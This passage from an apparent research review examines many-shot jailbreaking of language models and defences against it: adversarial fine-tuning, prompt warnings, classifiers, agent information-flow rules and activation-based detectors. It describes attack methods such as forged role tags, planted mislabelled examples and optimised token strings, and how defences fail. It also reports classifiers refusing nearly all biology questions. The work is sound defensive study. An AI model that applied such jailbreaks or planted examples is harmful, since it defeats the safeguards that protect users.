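| Insults (used in training) | Real | 3–4% | 97–100% |
| Insults (used in training) | Forged | 27–46% | 98–99% |
| Harmful set A (used in training) | Real | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful set A (used in training) | Forged | 99% | 97–98% |
| Harmful set B | Real | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful set B | Forged | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful set C | Real | 78–79% | 96% |
| Harmful set C | Forged | 100% | 99–100% |

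The training nearly eliminated bad replies, including on two sets of harmful requests left out of the training. Stripping the tags was enough to stop the attack on all three sets of harmful requests, but not on the insults.

Training also stopped additional demonstrations from making harmful answers more likely on the insults and on sets B and C, where the trained model's curve was flat or sloped slightly the other way. On set A the curve became flatter but still fell, so more demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely. This is slightly odd, because set A was in the training data and sets B and C were not.

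Ackerman and Panickssery used a parity task to test whether the trained model could still learn from examples. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with the matching list of "odds" and "evens", and the prompt contained no instructions. The trained model did about as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on a standard conversation test did not change significantly.

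This is direct evidence against the claim that a model cannot lose the weakness without losing in-context learning. But the parity task is an easy case, because it doesn't contradict anything the model learned earlier and the training data included number puzzles to protect this sort of ability. Film reviews with swapped labels, which do contradict earlier learning, would be a better test. The parity task would not detect damage to the model's ability to learn swapped labels.

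The training made the model's style slightly worse. In long, friendly conversations, the trained model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw both models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's a little over half the time and the trained model's about a fifth of the time. When they saw the trained model's replies alone, they rarely found them inappropriate, except in one set of varied real conversations, where the original model did about as badly. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

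A second version of the training also had the model predict some of the bad answers inside the forged dialogues, to help it distinguish real assistant turns from fake ones. This flattened the curves very well, as one would expect if the model had learned to treat such dialogues as something attackers write. The researchers did not pursue it because it might also have taught the model the bad behaviour.

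### Why the two results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery believe that the examples with forged tags allowed the fine-tuned model to generalise beyond the attacks it had trained on. They report that it did not do so when those examples were left out of the training set. The forged tags meant that the model could not rely on one exact format, so it presumably had to recognise the attack by its content.

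They have another explanation for why stripping the tags worked so well on Llama when unfamiliar tags had hardly hindered the attack on Claude 2.0. An 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at working out who is speaking when the tags are unfamiliar, and the forged dialogue would then fail because the model couldn't follow it. A larger model would follow it better, so stripping would protect it less, and they expect that fine-tuning would then have a clearer advantage.

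The two studies also differ in whether they tested attacks longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful exchanges or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48 of either, so their model never faced a longer attack than it had trained on. A model that has learned to refuse after 40 harmful exchanges will probably refuse after 48, but it might not after 4,000.

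Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the models that Anil and colleagues trained had learned to resist prompts of up to ten demonstrations, their curves should have been flat up to ten and fallen after that. The exponent hardly changed, which suggests that the training did not teach this resistance even for short prompts. The studies also differed in their models, amount of training and mix of data, and no published experiment has changed these one at a time.

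### How far the flat curve can be trusted

The result comes from one small model, and Ackerman and Panickssery used a window of 8,192 tokens. They acknowledge that the curve could start to fall in longer prompts, but think this unlikely because the power law Anil and colleagues found held into the hundreds of demonstrations. However, those models had not had the new training. There is more reason to expect a change in a model trained to resist prompts of up to 65 demonstrations, once prompts go beyond that number.

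Their forecast for set A is less reassuring than the table. In the original model, harmful replies began when the average negative log-likelihood per token fell to about 1. From the slope that remained after training, they expected the trained model to reach that level at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the window they used, but only about a thirtieth of a million-token window. If the forecast is right, the training delays the attack on set A but does not prevent it. The forecast extrapolates far beyond a short range of data, so it may well be wrong in either direction. It would be easy to check, since Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

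The test also did not include an attacker who adapts. The forged tags varied, but they came from the same kind of list as the ones in training. A real attacker could study the trained model and look for a way of presenting the attack that still works against it. The result on unseen requests is encouraging, but sets B and C changed only what the user asked for and kept the basic form of the attack the same.

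### From short prompts to long ones

Developers can't easily train on every prompt length, because long prompts take a lot of compute to process and context windows keep growing. It would help a great deal if training on short attacks also protected against long ones.

There is some theory in favour of this. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied a simplified transformer that learns linear relationships from examples in its prompt. An attacker adds examples at the end and alters their inputs, within a fixed limit, to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. After training against $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ of them has an upper bound that depends on the ratio

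$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

To keep this ratio fixed, a developer only has to increase the number of altered training examples in proportion to the square root of the number of examples in the attack. If 10 were enough against 100, then 100 would be enough against 10,000.

If the same rule held for many-shot prompts, protecting a million-token window would require training on prompts with only about 54 demonstrations. Such a window holds about 2,900 demonstrations of the length that Anil and colleagues used, and the square root of 2,900 is 54. The longest attacks in Ackerman and Panickssery's training set are close to that length. But the theory leaves out a constant that could make the real number much larger. It also assumes that the altered examples do not greatly outnumber the clean ones, whereas a many-shot prompt may contain only bad examples. The result of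 Anil and colleagues is also evidence against the rule. Training on ten demonstrations should, under the rule, give some protection against 30, but it left the exponent unchanged.

Fu and colleagues also ran experiments on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different attack. In this attack, a computer search finds a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request. Training on strings of 20 tokens reduced the attack's success rate by at least 30% for strings of up to 120 tokens. When the test used the same search method as the training, the success rate followed the square-root ratio closely in all five models. With other search methods, the relationship held in only some of the models.

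The protection carried over less well to one attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language instead of using such strings. Training cut that attack's success rate on one model from 84% to around 50%, and training on longer strings did not help further. Fu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attack work by different mechanisms. Many-shot prompts also consist of ordinary language, so the experiments provide less evidence about them than the theory might seem to.

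*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) is more relevant, although it also uses toy regression problems. It reports that ordinary training did not make in-context learning robust, but that small GPT-2-style transformers trained against $K$ altered examples also resisted attacks that altered more than $K$ examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a theoretical paper, covers sorting points into bell-shaped clusters. Its analysis includes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is roughly what Millière would predict. Proofs about linear transformers cannot establish how large that trade-off would be in a language model.

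### Training against changes in the activations

Another approach, latent adversarial training, alters the model's activations directly instead of using long prompts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to the residual stream at four layers that would make the model give a harmful answer. They then trained the model to refuse despite those changes.

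They tested the result with many-shot prompts combined with optimised strings. The attack's success rate fell from 20.8% to zero in Llama 2 7B Chat and from 16.5% to zero in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In Llama 3, ordinary refusal training had already reduced it to 3.3%. The score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The training had not targeted many-shot prompts, so it apparently taught something more general than how to recognise a long list of harmful exchanges. If demonstrations work by gradually shifting a model's activations, training the model to resist that shift should help regardless of which text causes it. But the researchers limited how much they changed the activations in training, and a long enough prompt might cause a larger shift. They did not publish a curve showing how the results change with the number of demonstrations, and the models' small context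 windows limit how many can be tested. Searching by hand, they also found some attack prompts that still worked.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of training is also limited to the narrow range of harmful behaviours that the researchers choose to provoke. It proposes a version that does not aim at particular harmful answers, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

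### An experiment on a current model

All of the training experiments described so far used models that are now old, and most used small ones. Current models also tend to reason before they answer, which could change the results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without any training against them, though there were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance from adversarial training. A new experiment would therefore have to test the model with reasoning switched on and off, to separate the effect of the training from that of the reasoning.

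The developer of a current model with a million-token window could settle the question by fine-tuning two copies, one on attacks of up to about 50 demonstrations, with real and forged tags, and the other on the same amount of ordinary safety data. It would then attack both copies with 1 to several thousand demonstrations and record how often each complied and the probability it assigned to harmful answers. The attacks should include behaviours and formats that were not in the training data, and some should come from people who know about the defence and have time to adapt to it. The developer would also measure how quickly each copy learns harmless rules from the prompt, including swapped labels.

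If the first copy's curve stayed flat up to thousands of demonstrations, and it still learned swapped labels as fast as the second copy, the weakness would be separable from in-context learning, and Millière's sixth step would be wrong. If the curve stayed flat but the model had become much worse at learning swapped labels, Millière would be right about the trade-off, and developers would have to decide whether to accept it. If the curve began to fall again beyond 50 demonstrations, training on short attacks would only have raised the number of demonstrations an attack needs. Training on longer attacks might still do better. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the test with a copy trained on attacks of several hundred demonstrations, and check whether the number at which the curve starts to fall grows faster than the number used in training.

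## Defences that do not look inside the model

Companies that run language models can defend against prompt injection before researchers agree on how demonstrations work or whether training can make a model ignore harmful ones. They control the software around the model, so they can screen its inputs and outputs and limit what it can do if misled. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a well-designed system may stay secure even if its language model is vulnerable. These defences also do not change the model's weights, so they avoid the damage to in-context learning that Millière expected from retraining.

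Each kind of defence relies on a different property of a taught pattern:

| Defence | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Screening the prompt | A strong pattern usually needs many examples, and their number or content may give it away |
| Adding text to the prompt | The model takes the added text into account along with the examples |
| Screening the answer | A jailbreak fails unless the model produces a harmful answer |
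| Limiting an agent's actions | The software knows which text came from outsiders, whatever that text contains |

### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

Anil and colleagues placed one warning before the user's prompt and another after it. In the first, they told Claude 2.0 that the question might be an attempt to trick it, that it could refuse, and that the question might also be harmless. With 205 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, the warnings cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The rate also stayed low for shorter prompts. This experiment only added fixed text to every prompt, although The Decoder described the method as one that classifies and modifies the prompt.

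According to the paper's main text, the 61% is for deception requests, but according to its appendix, it is for 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because undefended Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 73% of deception requests at that length, but to about 59% of requests on average across the four categories.

This is a large effect for a few sentences of text. But Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests, and the attacks they used were not designed to get around the warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such warnings as useful practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

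In-context defence turns the attacker's method around by placing demonstrations of refusal before the user's message. Wei and colleagues proposed it in their study of short harmful prompts. These are the rates at which Vicuna 7B, a small open model, complied with harmful requests:

| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal added | Two refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
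| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

The defence worked much better against strings of odd-looking tokens that a computer search had found using other models. Two refusals cut the success rate of these strings from 60% to 4% in Vicuna and from 21% to zero in Llama 2. When the search took the refusals into account, the average success rate across three models fell only from 65% to 40%. The defence added at most 2% to computing time and had little effect on scores on two general benchmarks.

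The evidence view would predict this, since two refusals can outweigh one harmful demonstration but not ten. Anil and colleagues found something similar with longer prompts. Placing 20 refusals before 205 harmful demonstrations reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%. A developer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

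Position in the prompt may explain part of the gap between 54% and 2%. The refusals all came before the harmful demonstrations, but one of the warnings came after the final question. Dai and Patel later found that harmful examples had more influence near the end of the prompt in three of the four models they tested. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers could also put the refusals after the conversation.

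### Filters for prompts and answers

A filter is usually a separate model that reads a prompt or an answer and decides whether to block it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that no filter will stop every new attack, and ask how quickly a developer can adapt one. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers retrained a prompt filter on them.

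The average success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The altered many-shot prompts contained more demonstrations, so the test is relevant to longer attacks, but the averages cover all six kinds of attack, not just many-shot prompts. Search patterns that match particular wording also worked well on the original kinds, but lost more of their effect on the altered versions than the filter did.

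The method depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on its models. A new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

For the most dangerous topics, Anthropic also filters answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic later reported that an updated version added 0.38% to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. In a public contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a domain.

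That system classified prompts and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in light of the prompt as the model writes, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the main one. False alarms from the cheaper classifier are acceptable because they lead only to a second check.

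Testers tried to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of each system:

| System | Computing cost relative to first generation | Serious failures per million attempts | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

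The final version needs so little extra compute because its first check uses the protected model's own activations, which makes it only partly an external defence. The two-stage version is entirely external. If the first generation in this comparison used as much compute as the original, the two-stage version would add roughly 7% to the compute needed to run a model.

The failure rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures, so the final version's lead over the two-stage one could easily be chance. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

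If one request in 100,000 were a real attack, a filter that refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, would block about 50 harmless requests for every attack. These false alarms mostly affect people who work near a forbidden topic. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic believed misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it accepted that there would be many false alarms there and sent the blocked requests to a less capable model.

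*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in one outside firm's test to an older model, and that another firm saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

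These results provide little evidence about very long prompts. In one comparison of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded exchanges to 20,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 60 demonstrations of the length Anil and colleagues used. Other researchers found that guard models miss more unsafe text as the input grows. A filter that reads only the answer avoids this problem because the answer stays short even when the prompt is long, but it lacks the context that made the exchange classifier better.

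### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers, and software can control actions with fixed rules. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action, such as sending out private data. Several of their designs enforce this:

- **Plan-then-execute:** the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, a planted calendar entry cannot make it take some other action.
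- **Dual model:** one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no, so one document cannot affect how the model reads another.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on the same principle. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything a model writes after reading untrusted data as untrusted. A rule outside the model blocks a consequential action unless the decision to take it depended only on trusted data. To keep the planning model's decisions trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted text with variable names, so the planner can forward an email without reading it. *Flowsh* (2026), another system for agents, uses the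 same rule.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. Planted commands succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and never against FIDES. But when there was no attack, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, and FIDES completed 50%. With the rule but not the variables, the basic agent completed 42%. FIDES completed more tasks with a stronger reasoning model, so the loss in completed tasks may be smaller today.

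### Patterns that change only the answer

These designs handle planted examples better than a command filter does, because the rule depends on where text came from, not on whether it contains an instruction. For example, if the software had labelled a past session untrusted, the transcript could not cause an agent that read it to take consequential actions.

The designs do much less to protect the content of an answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the planted calendar entry could still change the body of the email to the boss. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and do not count attacks that only alter text as successes. They note that an email could still cause the agent to produce an empty summary. A stricter rule could also require the content to be trusted, but then the agent could not send anyone a summary of ordinary email. *Trustworthy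 Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) likewise does not claim to clean free-form text perfectly.

Costa and colleagues also propose limiting the model that reads untrusted text to a yes or a no, which leaves little room for an injected command. This would not help a shop that sorts reviews using a collection in which an attacker has planted mislabelled examples, because the attacker only wants to change the answer from "positive" to "negative" or the reverse. Map-reduce would stop one review from influencing another, but the shop puts labelled reviews in the prompt so that they will influence the answer. The shop would do better to use only examples that its own staff had labelled.

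Labels of this kind do not stop an ordinary many-shot jailbreak either, because FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted. For narrow applications, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the user's prompt once the software has turned it into, say, a database query. This would also remove any demonstrations in the prompt. A general chatbot cannot do this because it needs the user's words to write its answer.

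### Whether several layers are enough

A filter has to distinguish bad examples from the harmless ones that users rely on, but bad examples may look harmless individually, as the mislabelled reviews do. Even checking the whole set may not be enough, because a prompt full of swapped labels could be either a researcher's experiment or an attack on a shop.

Defenders can reply that no single layer has to be perfect. If a prompt filter and an answer filter each missed one attack in ten, and their errors were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. Anthropic uses its classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and later monitoring. It also charges for some requests that its classifiers block, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts would have to pay for many of the failed attempts.

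However, the errors are probably not independent. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the larger one agreed with a check on the model's activations, and combining the two classifiers brought only modest gains. Making successful attacks rare also helps a lot against someone who needs many answers, but less if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues therefore say the value of rapid response depends on how misuse happens.

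An answer filter is less effective against planted examples that cause wrong but innocent-looking answers, because those answers contain nothing forbidden. The shop could instead run reviews with known labels through its sorter and check the results. This tests the taught mapping directly, and the shop doesn't need to know how the model learned it. But if the planted examples affected only one product, the test would reveal the problem only if it included reviews of that product.

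## What a defence would need to know about the model's internals

A filter outside the model can miss a taught pattern when the examples and the answers both look innocent, as they do in a collection of mislabelled reviews. But a model can follow a pattern only if its activations carry some trace of it, so a defence that reads or changes activations might catch what the filter misses. How well this could work depends on five questions:

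1. **Location:** where in the network does the model represent the taught mapping?
2. **Separation:** can a defence tell a harmful mapping from the harmless ones that users want the model to learn?
3. **Control:** does changing the representation change what the model does?
4. **Prediction:** can a developer work out in advance how many demonstrations will tip the model over?
5. **Robustness:** do the answers hold for large models, and for attackers who know about the defence?

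Some defences need to know less than others. A detector can flag a mapping even if nobody knows how to alter it. Steering a model away from a mapping requires more knowledge, because a mistake about where the mapping is, or whether it can be separated from the rest of what the model does, would damage the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

### Location

Researchers know more about where models represent harmless rules than harmful ones. In off-by-one addition, a handful of attention heads carry the rule "add one" to the final answer. Ye, Jia and Ren compared these heads in Llama 2 7B with the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues had found in the same model, and found no overlap. The function-vector heads are all before layer 20, while the heads for off-by-one addition are in layers 29 to 31, at the end of the network. Ye, Jia and Ren suspect that a model uses the late heads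 only for two-step tasks, in which it needs its ordinary answer before it can change it.

Defenders against many-shot jailbreaking therefore have at least two places to look for the mapping. It should appear in late layers if the model first prepares a refusal and then replaces it with compliance, or earlier if the demonstrations lead the model to a different behaviour from the start. Yin, Han and Li's pooled results slightly favour the earlier layers, where they found most of the heads that contributed less to refusal under attack.

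Even the best description of the circuit a model uses to follow a harmless rule has gaps. Researchers judge a circuit by whether its parts reproduce the behaviour on their own, whether it leaves out anything that matters, and whether it includes anything unnecessary. Ye, Jia and Ren acknowledge that their circuit does not fully meet the first two standards, despite their best efforts. Missing parts are a bigger problem for a defence than for an explanation, because a harmful pattern might still work through a part that nobody has found.

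The refusal that a harmful mapping has to overcome is somewhat easier to locate. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, such as questions about how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the run on the bomb prompt into the run on the cake prompt, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused to help with the cake.

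Unsurprisingly, copying the activations at the word "bomb" caused refusals. At the tokens just after it, copying activations from the early layers had little effect, but copying them from the middle layers had a very strong one. The effect faded over the next few tokens and partly returned at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this path the refusal trajectory. They first saw it in a single pair of prompts on Qwen2.5 3B, and they found the same pattern when they averaged over 40 pairs.

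Much earlier work looked for refusal only at the end of the prompt, where the effect is weaker than at its peak. However, these prompts were only a sentence long. In a many-shot prompt, the final request may come after tens of thousands of tokens, and the effect could rise and fall quite differently.

### Separation

Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering as well as fine-tuning against many-shot prompts. They thought a model might stop continuing the bad answers if its activations marked those answers as the user's text and not its own. They tested three steering directions. The first came from their earlier work on how a model recognises its own writing. They calculated the second from the difference between the model's activations at real user tags and at real assistant tags, and the third from the difference between its activations on the text inside those tags.

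They added these directions at various layers and strengths, scaling the added vector either to a fixed size or to a percentage of the size of the activations. Every version either was too weak to reduce the jailbreak or disrupted both the jailbreak and normal in-context learning.

This is a bad sign for steering, but it doesn't show that separation is impossible. All three directions were about who was speaking, not whether the answers were harmful. Changing the tags had only a small effect on the slope, which suggests that the speaker matters little to how a model learns from examples. If so, these directions were unlikely to separate good learning from bad. A direction for the harmful behaviour itself might do better. Bigelow and colleagues could offset demonstrations of a persona by steering against it, but we can't tell from persona questions how the same steering would affect a user's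 house style or French vocabulary.

Removing attention heads has a similar problem. Halawi and colleagues found that switching off five heads made GPT-J less likely to copy wrong labels. Ye, Jia and Ren warn that disabling such heads, or those used for off-by-one addition, could harm useful abilities, because the off-by-one heads also help with ciphers and base-8 arithmetic.

The base-8 results show how closely the good and bad effects are tied together. The researchers sorted the sums by which digits of the ordinary answer need correcting, gave Gemma 2 9B 100 prompts of each kind, and counted the answers in which it corrected exactly the right digits:

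| What the ordinary sum needs | Right with the heads intact | Right with six heads' outputs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93 | 100 |
| A correction to both digits | 16 | 0 |
| A correction to the last digit only | 14 | 0 |

Replacing the heads' outputs stopped Gemma from changing answers that were already right, but it also stopped the few useful corrections the model had made before. The intervention removed the model's ability to adjust an answer in response to examples, whether the adjustment was good or bad.

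The same heads also wrote something different into the residual stream when the examples instead taught Gemma to add two or to subtract. Their activity therefore indicates only that the model is applying some rule from the prompt, not which rule. If heads of this kind are involved in many-shot jailbreaking, a defence would do better to read their output than to switch them off.

Reading the rule from the model's activations would still not be enough to identify an attack that uses swapped labels, because the activations may be much the same whether the swap comes from a researcher's experiment or from reviews planted in a shop's collection. A person or other software would have to supply the information that the shop did not want the labels swapped.

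### A detector that follows the refusal signal

A harmful request is easier to detect than a harmful rule, because safety training has already taught the model to react to one. Hu and colleagues used the refusal trajectory to build a detector called SALO. It works in four steps:

1. The detector collects the model's activations from a chosen band of layers for every token in the prompt, and arranges them in a grid with layers on one axis and tokens on the other.
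2. It slides small filters across the grid. Each filter covers three layers and two, three or five tokens, so it can respond to a short stretch of the trajectory.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response found anywhere in the prompt.
4. It combines these responses into a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out known jailbreaks. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 10% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are safe. They compared SALO with a linear probe, a simpler classifier that also reads activations. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each detected. A "forced opening" makes the model's answer begin with words of agreement. A computer search produced both the odd strings and the jailbreaks in ordinary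 prose.

| Model | Detector | Plain request | Forced opening | Odd string | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Linear probe | 99.0% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| Mistral 7B | SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 98.7% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% |
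| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

SALO's main advantage over the simpler probe is consistency, since the probe does about as well on some attacks but much worse on others. SALO's false alarm rate is too high for it to block prompts by itself. XSTest is deliberately hard, so the rate would be lower in normal use, but Hu and colleagues give results for only this one threshold.

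None of these four kinds of prompt is many-shot, and the results may not carry over to prompts that are. In a transformer, a token can affect only the activations at its own position and later ones. If an attacker adds an odd string after a harmful request, the string cannot erase the signal that formed as the model processed the request. Hu and colleagues use this to explain why their detector works on attacks it was not trained on. But the demonstrations in a many-shot prompt come before the final request, so they can alter every activation from that request onwards. Chen and colleagues recorded drift in the activations for a harmful request, which suggests that the demonstrations do alter them.

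SALO might still catch a many-shot prompt by its first demonstration. Nothing precedes the first harmful request, so the model should react to it roughly as it would to any other, and SALO needs only one strong reaction. It would then be detecting harmful requests rather than the taught mapping. It would probably miss Anil and colleagues' prompts that taught insults, because the questions in those were harmless, and swapped labels should not trigger it either.

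Long prompts also create more chances for a false alarm. The researchers left out training prompts of more than 400 tokens, which is only a little longer than one of Anil and colleagues' policy-breaking demonstrations. Suppose each harmless stretch of 400 tokens has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others. A harmless document of 70,000 tokens would then set it off 16% of the time, and one of a million tokens 92% of the time. Averaging the responses instead of keeping the strongest would avoid this, but the signal occupies so few positions that averaging hides it. When the researchers tried averaging on Llama 3.1 8B, detection of the jailbreaks in ordinary prose fell from 100% to zero.

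### Control

Researchers have good evidence that a few attention heads can control whether a model follows a harmless rule, because replacing those heads' outputs made a model return from off-by-one addition to ordinary addition. Hu and colleagues also showed that a signal from a harmful prompt is enough to make a model refuse a harmless one. They acknowledge that this does not identify the heads or other parts necessary for refusal.

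The evidence on many-shot prompts is more discouraging. Ackerman and Panickssery wondered whether steering had failed because the model had never seen such vectors and treated them as noise. They therefore added vectors during fine-tuning to mark each token as the user's or the assistant's. They tried the three directions from the steering experiments, arbitrary vectors unrelated to normal activations, and vectors adjusted during training. None reliably did better than fine-tuning without added vectors.

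Next they tried to teach the model what the labels meant. They showed it a series of random tokens, half labelled as user and half as assistant, and had it output only the assistant's tokens. The model learned to do this perfectly and could also pick out the first or last assistant token. It was much worse at saying whether the user or the assistant had produced a labelled text. What it learned had no effect on whether it refused a many-shot attack.

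The model could therefore read information about the speaker without using it to decide whether to follow the pattern. This counts against the idea that correcting role confusion would be enough to stop many-shot jailbreaking. It doesn't refute the role-confusion theory, because training had added these labels from outside, and the model's own representation of roles may affect its behaviour more. The experiments also used only one small model. To settle the question, researchers could use role probes to find the model's own representation, change it directly, and measure whether the power law's intercept or exponent changes.

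### Prediction

In principle, a developer could measure a model's constants on short prompts and use Bigelow and colleagues' formula for the crossover point to set a limit on longer ones. But the answer is very sensitive to the discount on later examples. The table uses the invented constants from the earlier example, with $g = 0.8$ for the evidence from the examples, and changes only the discount $a$:

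| Initial resistance | $a=0.4$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=-4$ | 15 demonstrations | 25 | 56 |
| $b=-8$ | 46 demonstrations | 100 | 316 |

An error of 0.1 in the discount roughly halves or doubles the predicted crossover for the less resistant model and can more than triple it for the more resistant one. The forecast is therefore least precise for the most resistant models, whose crossovers are also furthest beyond the prompts a developer can easily test. The choice of formula adds uncertainty, since several curves fit the existing data about equally well.

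Instead of forecasting from short prompts, a monitor might be able to track the model's activations as a conversation grows and stop the conversation when they get close to a dangerous region. The drift Chen and colleagues found is gradual, which is encouraging. However, a useful monitor needs a threshold that the activations reliably cross before the model complies, and a drift in the average over many prompts does not guarantee that they will cross it in time on every prompt. Researchers would have to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and test it on longer prompts about other subjects.

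### Robustness

Engineers call a safety mechanism fail-closed if it defaults to denial when part of it breaks, like a lock that stays shut in a power cut. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that refusal in current models is fail-open. Other researchers had found that refusal involves several directions in the activations, but Coalson and Hong found that removing just one made four models comply with most or many harmful requests. All six kinds of jailbreak they tested also reduced the activation along that direction, by up to 83%.

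Their remedy is to train a model to refuse in several independent ways. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction from earlier rounds, from the activations at all layers and positions.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

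If $h$ is the activation at some position and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover all the refusal directions found so far, the removal is

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The second term is the part of $h$ along the known refusal directions. Without it, the model can learn to refuse only in some other way. The researchers ran ten rounds on each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

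Coalson and Hong's method reduced the average success rate of the six jailbreaks from about 28% to 1.6%. Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues used, reduced it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods was not quite statistically significant. Models defended with Coalson and Hong's method answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% after latent adversarial training and about 95% for the original models.

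To test whether the routes were independent, the researchers removed the directions from a trained Llama 3 8B one after another. Compliance with harmful requests rose only from zero to 1%, even with all ten removed. It rose to 97% in a comparison model that could keep relying on older directions because the researchers had blocked only the newest one in each round.

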